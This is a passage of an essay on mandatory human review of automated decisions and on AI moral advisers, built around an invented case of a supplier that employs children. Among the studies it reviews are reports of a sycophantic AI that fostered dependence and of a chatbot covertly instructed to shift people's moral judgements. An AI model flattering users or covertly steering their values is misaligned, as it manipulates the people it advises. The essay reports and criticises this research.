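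eBay disputes are usually about parcels, so we can infer little from them about losing a home. But the general point is sound, and dignity depends on more than whether a person took part. An officer who reads the file, phones the owner and explains why she is ending a twenty-year relationship shows him some respect, even though he loses. He gets none if someone he never hears from signs the notice in twenty seconds, and he couldn't tell that letter from an automatic one. Most mandates require someone to review the decision, but not to talk to the person affected, so although they may improve accuracy, they can't secure much dignity.

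Under Nevada's plan, the AI drafts the ruling and its analysis from the transcript and evidence, and a human referee signs if she agrees. In five minutes she can check that the draft is coherent, but she could hardly read the transcript of a long hearing. The claimant would receive reasons in the referee's name that do not describe how the referee, or anyone else, reached a view. If the referee disagrees, she revises the draft and the department investigates the discrepancy. An investigation could help the department find faults in the software, but because the referee can avoid one by agreeing, she also has a reason to agree.

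Unequal treatment is a better ground for complaint than the mere absence of a human. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the ability of elites to get human attention while everyone else receives automated approximations, and gives examples from legal services and the moderation of online content. If the manufacturer assigns a person to its multinational suppliers and software to the family foundry, the foundry has a lower status even if the software makes no mistakes. Mandatory human judgement would remove this difference, but so would using the same software for every supplier.

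### Who may hold public power

The public can question, dismiss or prosecute the officials who exercise power on its behalf, but nobody can do this to software. Supporters of mandatory human judgement conclude that an official must take every decision by which the state uses its power against someone. This argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake, but it doesn't apply to the pump manufacturer, which holds no public office.

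The conclusion is broader than the premises allow. A minister can answer for a whole system, as Albania's prime minister formally does for Diella. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. The EDPS notes that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. After days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The advisory group had provided only the appearance of accountability, which in the end came through ministers who feared the voters.

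Responsibility at the top is less useful to someone with an unusual problem, because a minister who answers for 500,000 letters can't explain any particular one. Relying on it also removes a practical limit on power. An official who must read each file can refuse an unlawful order, and a department can act against only as many people as its officials can handle. Huq calls this effect friction, and suggests that keeping a human involved in the use of armed drones might prevent a rapid increase in their use. But friction also slows desirable actions. A rule requiring human judgement would have restrained Robodebt's letters, but it would also have delayed benefits if it had covered payments, so legislators should apply it to coercion and not to government decisions in general.

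Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have usually relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has moral claims behind it, but the analysis is weaker, because it isn't obvious that having a human review each person's case solves the problems of scale and power that people worry about. Political support is mixed. Britain relaxed its rule while California was adopting one for dismissals.

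### What could replace a mandate

Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. He prefers to protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop as well as inside it. Several alternatives fit that description, and each addresses different arguments.

| Alternative | What it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
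|---|---|---|
| Proof before use that oversight works | Reviewers who can't do the job or who lend cover to bad systems | Circumstances that nobody thought to test |
| Independent audit | Bias, inconsistency and patterns across many cases | The individual's claim to reasons |
| Strict liability | The lack of anyone to answer, and blame falling on reviewers | Losses that the law doesn't cover or the victim can't prove |
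| Appeal instead of prior review | Missing facts, the claim to reasons and the cost of delay | People who don't know about the decision or can't wait |
| A ban on automating some decisions | The objections about reasons and public power | Human inconsistency and delay |

Green proposes the first of these for government. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports any human oversight it intends to rely on. The public would then review this justification and approve or reject it before the agency could use the system. For example, a benefits office might give its officers 500 old cases with known outcomes, some with planted errors. If the officers and the software together did worse than the software alone, the office could not cite the officers as a safeguard. But officers try harder in a test than in an ordinary week, so the agency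 would need to repeat the test later. Public approval is also hard to apply to private companies, because suppliers don't elect their directors.

Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the suppliers it rates at a 30% risk of failure fail. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean that the tool uses sound training data, meets the industry's standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the details need more work. Coglianese adds that putting the idea into practice would require testing and repeated audits. An auditor can find that a system marks down one region's foundries, which no single supplier could discover. But a system can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about the foundry, and Huq accepts that the foundry's owner would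 then have no complaint unless the system itself was flawed.

Audits also need enforcement. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers can judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

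Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm even without proof that it was careless. It addresses the responsibility gap directly, since nobody has to show what the makers could have predicted, and the company pays instead of the officer. If the manufacturer had to pay for the harm that its mistakes do to suppliers and their workers, it would also have a reason to employ careful reviewers without being ordered to.

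Existing law offers only partial protection against harmful automated decisions. A company that breaks a contract usually owes damages even if it was careful, but it has no such duty to a foundry that its software leaves off a shortlist. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of fault. However, it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for lost orders. Liability may also compensate the foundry's owner without giving him an explanation.

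A right of appeal costs less than prior review because people review only disputed decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for such a right, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems as a whole. An appeal gives the foundry a chance to mention the flood and get an answer. But many people never appeal, and Huq expects people with money and education to appeal most. If a system makes 300 wrong decisions, a fifth of the people affected appeal, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, appeals correct only 36. Appeals therefore work best when the organisation tells people about the decision plainly and suspends it until the appeal is decided.

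A ban goes further than a mandate. Under a mandate, the officer may start from the software's recommendation, while a strict ban would prevent her from seeing it and so remove its influence. As a partial example, the AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited AI that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime, but it allows AI to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The person must therefore have evidence before the software contributes, which is a stronger requirement than a signature afterwards.

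Huq's own limits on automation suggest where such bans make sense. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little past data, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where a decision has an ethical component, as many in this field do. Software can estimate how often a foundry will deliver late, but how to weigh thirty jobs against a 10% saving can't be worked out from past deliveries. A person has to decide that, either once, in a policy the software must follow, or separately for each supplier. Deciding once takes less work and treats suppliers alike, but deciding each time keeps the officer in practice and lets her notice when the policy produces a result that nobody at the manufacturer would defend.

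## Supporting ethical judgement and replacing it

A company can reserve a hard moral question for a person and still let software settle most of it before she signs. Suppose the pump manufacturer's software gives a red rating to a foreign brass workshop that makes valve handles, because a local news report and an auditor's note both mention children polishing metal there. If the purchasing officer ends the contract, she protects the manufacturer from scandal, but the children lose their wages and may end up in more dangerous work instead of school. She could instead keep the contract and pay for remedies, but these may fail, and meanwhile the manufacturer would be buying from a workshop that employs children.

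In this invented case, the workshop employs 40 adults and six children, and each child earns 60 euros a month. Replacing the children's wages would cost 4,320 euros a year, schooling 1,800 and unannounced visits 4,000. The total of 10,120 euros is about 5% of a contract worth 200,000.

### The steps of an ethical judgement

The officer's judgement has six steps, and software can help with each of them or take it over.

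| Step | At the workshop | How software can help | How software can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is at stake | Seeing that the red rating is about children | Searching reports in languages she can't read | She never hears of harms it doesn't search for |
| Finding the facts | Ages, hours, tasks, family income | Collecting records and showing where they conflict | It presents guesses as facts |
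| Framing the options | Ending, suspending, or staying with a plan | Suggesting remedies that other buyers have tried | It offers only "end" or "keep" |
| Weighing values that conflict | Schooling, adult jobs, the manufacturer's reputation | Showing which option each order of priorities favours | A hidden formula fixes the weights |
| Deciding | Choosing, and committing the money | Setting out what each choice would require | Its recommendation takes effect unless she objects |
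| Answering for the result | Explaining the choice to the families and to her director | Checking a year later whether the children are in school | It writes her reasons for her |

People rarely take these steps in order. If the officer learns that the nearest school is full, she has to reconsider the options. Software is most clearly useful for finding facts, and it is hardest to notice software replacing human judgement when it frames the decision. If the officer's screen offers only "end" and "keep", she can choose freely between them and never consider a third option, such as staying with a plan in place.

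Software replaces an officer's ethical judgement when it settles a step that determines the outcome and she neither does that step herself nor examines how the software did it. This can happen even if her review is meaningful in the sense used so far. She might have the time and authority to reject the advice, phone the workshop and correct a child's age, yet accept a formula whose weights she has never seen. The boundary isn't sharp, because everyone relies on others for part of a judgement. But an officer who trusts a translator hands over much less of the moral question than one who trusts a formula to compare a child's schooling with an adult's job.

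### A score with a recommendation

The simplest design shows one line, such as "child labour risk 87/100, end contract". It is quick, and suppliers with the same evidence get the same result. But the score doesn't measure what will happen to the children. If the provider built it to measure the buyer's exposure, ending the contract will nearly always look best, because that removes the exposure, while keeping the supplier costs 10,120 euros a year. The officer may then mistake an estimate of her employer's risk for a moral verdict.

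*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) uses the term "exhaustive enhancement" for leaving moral decisions entirely to a machine. The definition includes systems that let people disobey but penalise them for it, so a score that an officer may reject comes close to exhaustive enhancement if her manager questions every rejection.

Lara and Deckers raise five objections to systems that replace human ethical judgement. People disagree about which moral theory the machine should apply, its designers can make mistakes, and the machine isn't a moral agent. Obeying it would also prevent moral progress, and people would lose the habit of moral reasoning.

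The objection about agency depends partly on the claim that a computer can't respond to a morally relevant fact unless someone specified in advance what to look for. Lara and Deckers imagine a man who finds unknown animals that look like mussels and is about to boil them when they speak to him. The claim is less convincing now than it was in 2019, because a current language model would very probably treat a talking animal as important without a rule about it. A system that reliably picks out the relevant facts could help the children at the workshop even if, as Lara and Deckers could reply, it feels nothing. The objection about disagreement has held up better, because the officer and the designer of the score could agree on every fact and still differ on how much the 40 adult jobs should count.

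### Options ranked by the officer's values

A second design gives the officer several options, with reasons for each and a list of what is still unknown. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a similar system. The user states her principles or answers questions from which the system infers them. The system then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those principles. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

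Giubilini and Savulescu observe that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who cares about animals may choose a restaurant by the colour of its sign because she has no time to find out where the meat comes from. They model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is disinterested, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser takes its values from the user, within basic limits such as never advising anyone to kill or steal.

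Suppose the officer puts the children's welfare first, adult jobs second and the manufacturer's reputation third. The adviser might rank keeping the contract with a remedy plan highest, then a three-month suspension, then ending the contract. It should also show her that nobody has confirmed the children's ages or whether the owner would accept unannounced visits. These gaps matter as much as the ranking, because the case for keeping the contract would be much weaker if he refused the visits.

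The adviser is harder to use in a company, because the officer is spending her employer's money. If she enters her own convictions, the decision about the workshop depends on which officer gets the file. If she enters company policy, the adviser helps her apply it, but she may never ask whether the policy is right.

Lara and Deckers object that the user is still too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only accepts or rejects the software's advice, and she doesn't need to understand how it follows from those values. If the software stopped working, she might judge no better than before. They also doubt that she would revise her values after a seemingly reliable machine had based its advice on them.

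Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice makes people reconsider. Someone with utilitarian principles might learn that he ought to give most of his income to charity, and then either give more than he used to or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding. This works when the advice is unwelcome, but an officer who already wanted to end the contract has no such reason to reconsider when advised to end it.

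### A system that asks first

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, in which a person gives her view, the software questions it, and she then decides. The assistant checks her factual claims, asks what her terms mean and looks for gaps in her logic. It also tells her when her view departs from common opinion or the main positions in ethics, warns her if she is tired or hungry, and helps her carry out what she decides.

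The officer might begin by writing that she will end the contract because the manufacturer doesn't tolerate child labour. The assistant could ask how old the children are and what she means by "child labour", since a 16-year-old who sweeps the yard on Saturdays is a different case from a 10-year-old at a polishing wheel. It could also remind her that last year she kept a supplier that had broken the rules on working hours, because its staff needed their jobs. She would then have to think of a reason for treating the two cases differently, and she may have a good one, for example that adults can agree to long hours and children can't.

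In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara argues that AI must increase people's capacity to decide reflectively if it is to improve them morally more than human teaching does. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars also prefer AI that helps people make moral judgements to AI that makes the judgements for them.

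The choice of questions can also steer the officer. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values, but an assistant that asked five questions about newspapers and none about the families would push her towards leaving. Someone should therefore read the questions it asks across many cases.

An assistant built on a language model may also flatter the officer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who took advice from a flattering AI about a conflict became less willing to repair it. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's perspective, yet participants trusted it more. At the manufacturer, such an assistant might praise the officer's firmness and fail to mention the families.

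Questioning also takes time. Forty minutes is reasonable for a decision that affects 46 workers, but the officer couldn't spend that long on each of a hundred alerts a week. If a child is in immediate danger, the officer should try to get the child away from the machine before reflecting on the contract.

### How people rate AI's moral advice

People tend to distrust moral advice from AI in principle but like it when they read it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and compared his replies with replies from GPT-4, which they had given one of his answers as a model of style. In a pilot, members of the public, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy read replies without knowing the source. When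 they had to choose the more useful advice, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

The main experiment had 642 participants. Those who saw only the dilemmas preferred to ask an AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both replies chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases when the replies were labelled by source, and in 53.7% when they were unlabelled. Reading the replies may not explain all of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%, because Meincke and colleagues asked the first group which source they would want and the second which reply was more useful. The gap of about seven percentage points between labelled and unlabelled advice is more reliable evidence of prejudice against AI. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

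People are also more willing to let AI check moral compliance than make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. This suggests that people would more readily accept software that compares the workshop's age records than software that decides whether to leave.

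None of these ratings show that the advice was right. Readers of an advice column can judge whether a reply is thoughtful, but they don't find out what happened to the person who followed it.

### Whether the advice changes moral judgements

The reasons given with advice are meant to help the officer think, but they can also make her more likely to follow it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, with 165 participants and 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered without outside influence. Others first heard answers that mostly went against usual moral opinion. These came either from people on a video call who were secretly working with the researchers or from a supposed AI, which was recordings in a robotic voice. For some participants, the "AI" added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning.

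The AI that gave reasons had more influence than the one that didn't, and its influence did not differ significantly from the human majority's. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's description of its measure is also confusing, because it treats closeness to answers derived from the uninfluenced group as conformity, although the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's views.

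In the human condition, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% with the reasoning AI. People seem to have gone along with the human group for appearances, whereas those who followed the AI's reasoning probably believed it.

A chatbot's effect on moral judgement may last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two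 weeks later. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

The persuasive chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless a participant's first rating was exactly 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people give them again, but Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), over 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a language model's counterarguments. Neither study had a human persuader for comparison, so a good argument from a colleague might have worked just as well.

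Changed opinions don't always change behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied people who talked to either a language model or another person about a decision that involved helping others. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did when the decision carried real incentives. The officer's decision is somewhere between a hypothetical choice and one with real incentives, because the consequences are real but the money isn't hers.

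*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations outside the laboratory in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices were acceptable and adopted its verdicts as their own standards. The choices were about personal matters such as dating and spending, and no employer expected the users to justify them.

### Moral skill that goes unused

Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology can weaken moral skill much as factory machines devalued the craft of machinists. People acquire moral skills through practice, and need them to develop practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. A technology that removes the practice could therefore damage their character even if it makes no bad decisions. Vallor also thinks technology could strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces don't currently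 favour this.

An officer who handles twelve child labour alerts a year learns which questions owners avoid and whom the families trust. If software settles eleven of those alerts each year, she needs twelve years to get the same practice. The remaining case is also likely to be the hardest, because it is the one the software did not settle.

Hovd (2023) criticises this account in *Tools of war and virtue*, arguing that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. The manufacturer's purchasing system, for example, might have a button for ending contracts but no budget line for school fees. A wise officer would then do no better than a thoughtless one, so training her wouldn't help.

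There is little direct evidence that moral skill decays. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that the literature on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual and narrative reviews. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study whose modest result fits the idea that AI displaces reflection. The persuasion experiments show that people's answers change, but they don't show that people become worse at reaching them. A proper test would have some officers work with advice for a year and others without it, then compare how both groups handle new cases unaided.

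Exercises might also replace lost practice in making ethical judgements. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports that participants in three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI became more engaged and reasoned better about moral questions. Pilots can't show whether these gains last, but a manufacturer could have its officers discuss an old case every month at little expense.

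### The case for letting software decide

If software reliably left the six children better off than the officer would, her moral development would be a poor reason to give them a worse result. This is the best argument for replacement. Lara and Deckers say that people should keep reasoning even if machines reason better, but that doesn't fully answer the argument, because the officer's mistakes would harm the children while she practised.

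Software may well be more consistent than the officer. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that outbreaks of plague in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while tuberculosis and malaria, which harmed more people, did not. The officer might likewise react strongly to a photograph of a child at a polishing wheel and overlook worse harm at a supplier that nobody has photographed.

Software can also draw on more knowledge than one person has. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* argues that AI could reduce moral errors from ignorance, confusion and bias, and uses kidney transplant allocation as its test case. A system with records of 200 similar workshops could show the officer how often remedy plans had got children into school. But someone has to collect those records, and a buyer that has ended a contract has little reason to check on the children afterwards.

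The officer also has a personal stake, because her director may blame her if she stays and a newspaper finds out, but probably won't if she leaves and the children end up somewhere worse. Software has no career to protect, and in the study of compliance and decision-making, 35% of people asked about compliance mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about moral decisions. But the company that sells the software does have a motive, because its customers want to avoid scandal.

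These advantages are strongest where the manufacturer has already settled what it values. If its policy bars anyone under 18 from working at a furnace, software can check the records and apply the rule. Whether to stay with the workshop is different, because the better choice depends on how much weight to give schooling, adult jobs and complicity. Some of the answer can still be measured. If the software's recommendations led to more children being in school a year later, across many cases, the officer would need a good reason to depart from them.

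### Testing whether the person still judges

A company that claims its software only supports its officers can check whether the officers still judge for themselves. The checks work only if officers are free to disagree with the software. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends interfaces that discourage default approvals and systems that don't penalise users for rejecting suggestions. It also advises organisations to reassess periodically how much people rely on the software.

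The officer should be able to give her own reasons. She can write down what she would do, and why, before she sees any advice. A colleague can later check whether her final reasons include anything that wasn't in the software's text, such as what a mother at the workshop told her by phone. The colleague can also ask her about something the advice didn't cover, such as what she would do if the owner replaced the six children with their 15-year-old brothers. Someone who has only adopted the software's reasons will probably struggle to answer.

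She should also sometimes depart from the advice. But a company can't tell from her override rate alone whether she judges for herself. To test this, a company with 40 purchasing officers could give them all the same old file, advising a random half to end the contract and the other half to keep it. If 18 of 20 end it in the first group and only 4 of 20 in the second, the advice has moved the decision by 70 percentage points. A small gap is a better sign, though officers who ignored all advice would produce one too.

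Finally, she should be able to decide without the software. The manufacturer could withhold the advice in one alert out of ten, chosen at random, and have a reviewer compare those files with the others. Nobody can mark the decision in a case like the workshop's as simply right or wrong, so the reviewer should look at the steps she took, such as finding out the children's ages, considering staying, and speaking to anyone who knew the families. If the files without advice became less thorough from year to year while the others did not, the manufacturer would have some of the evidence of moral deskilling that researchers still lack.
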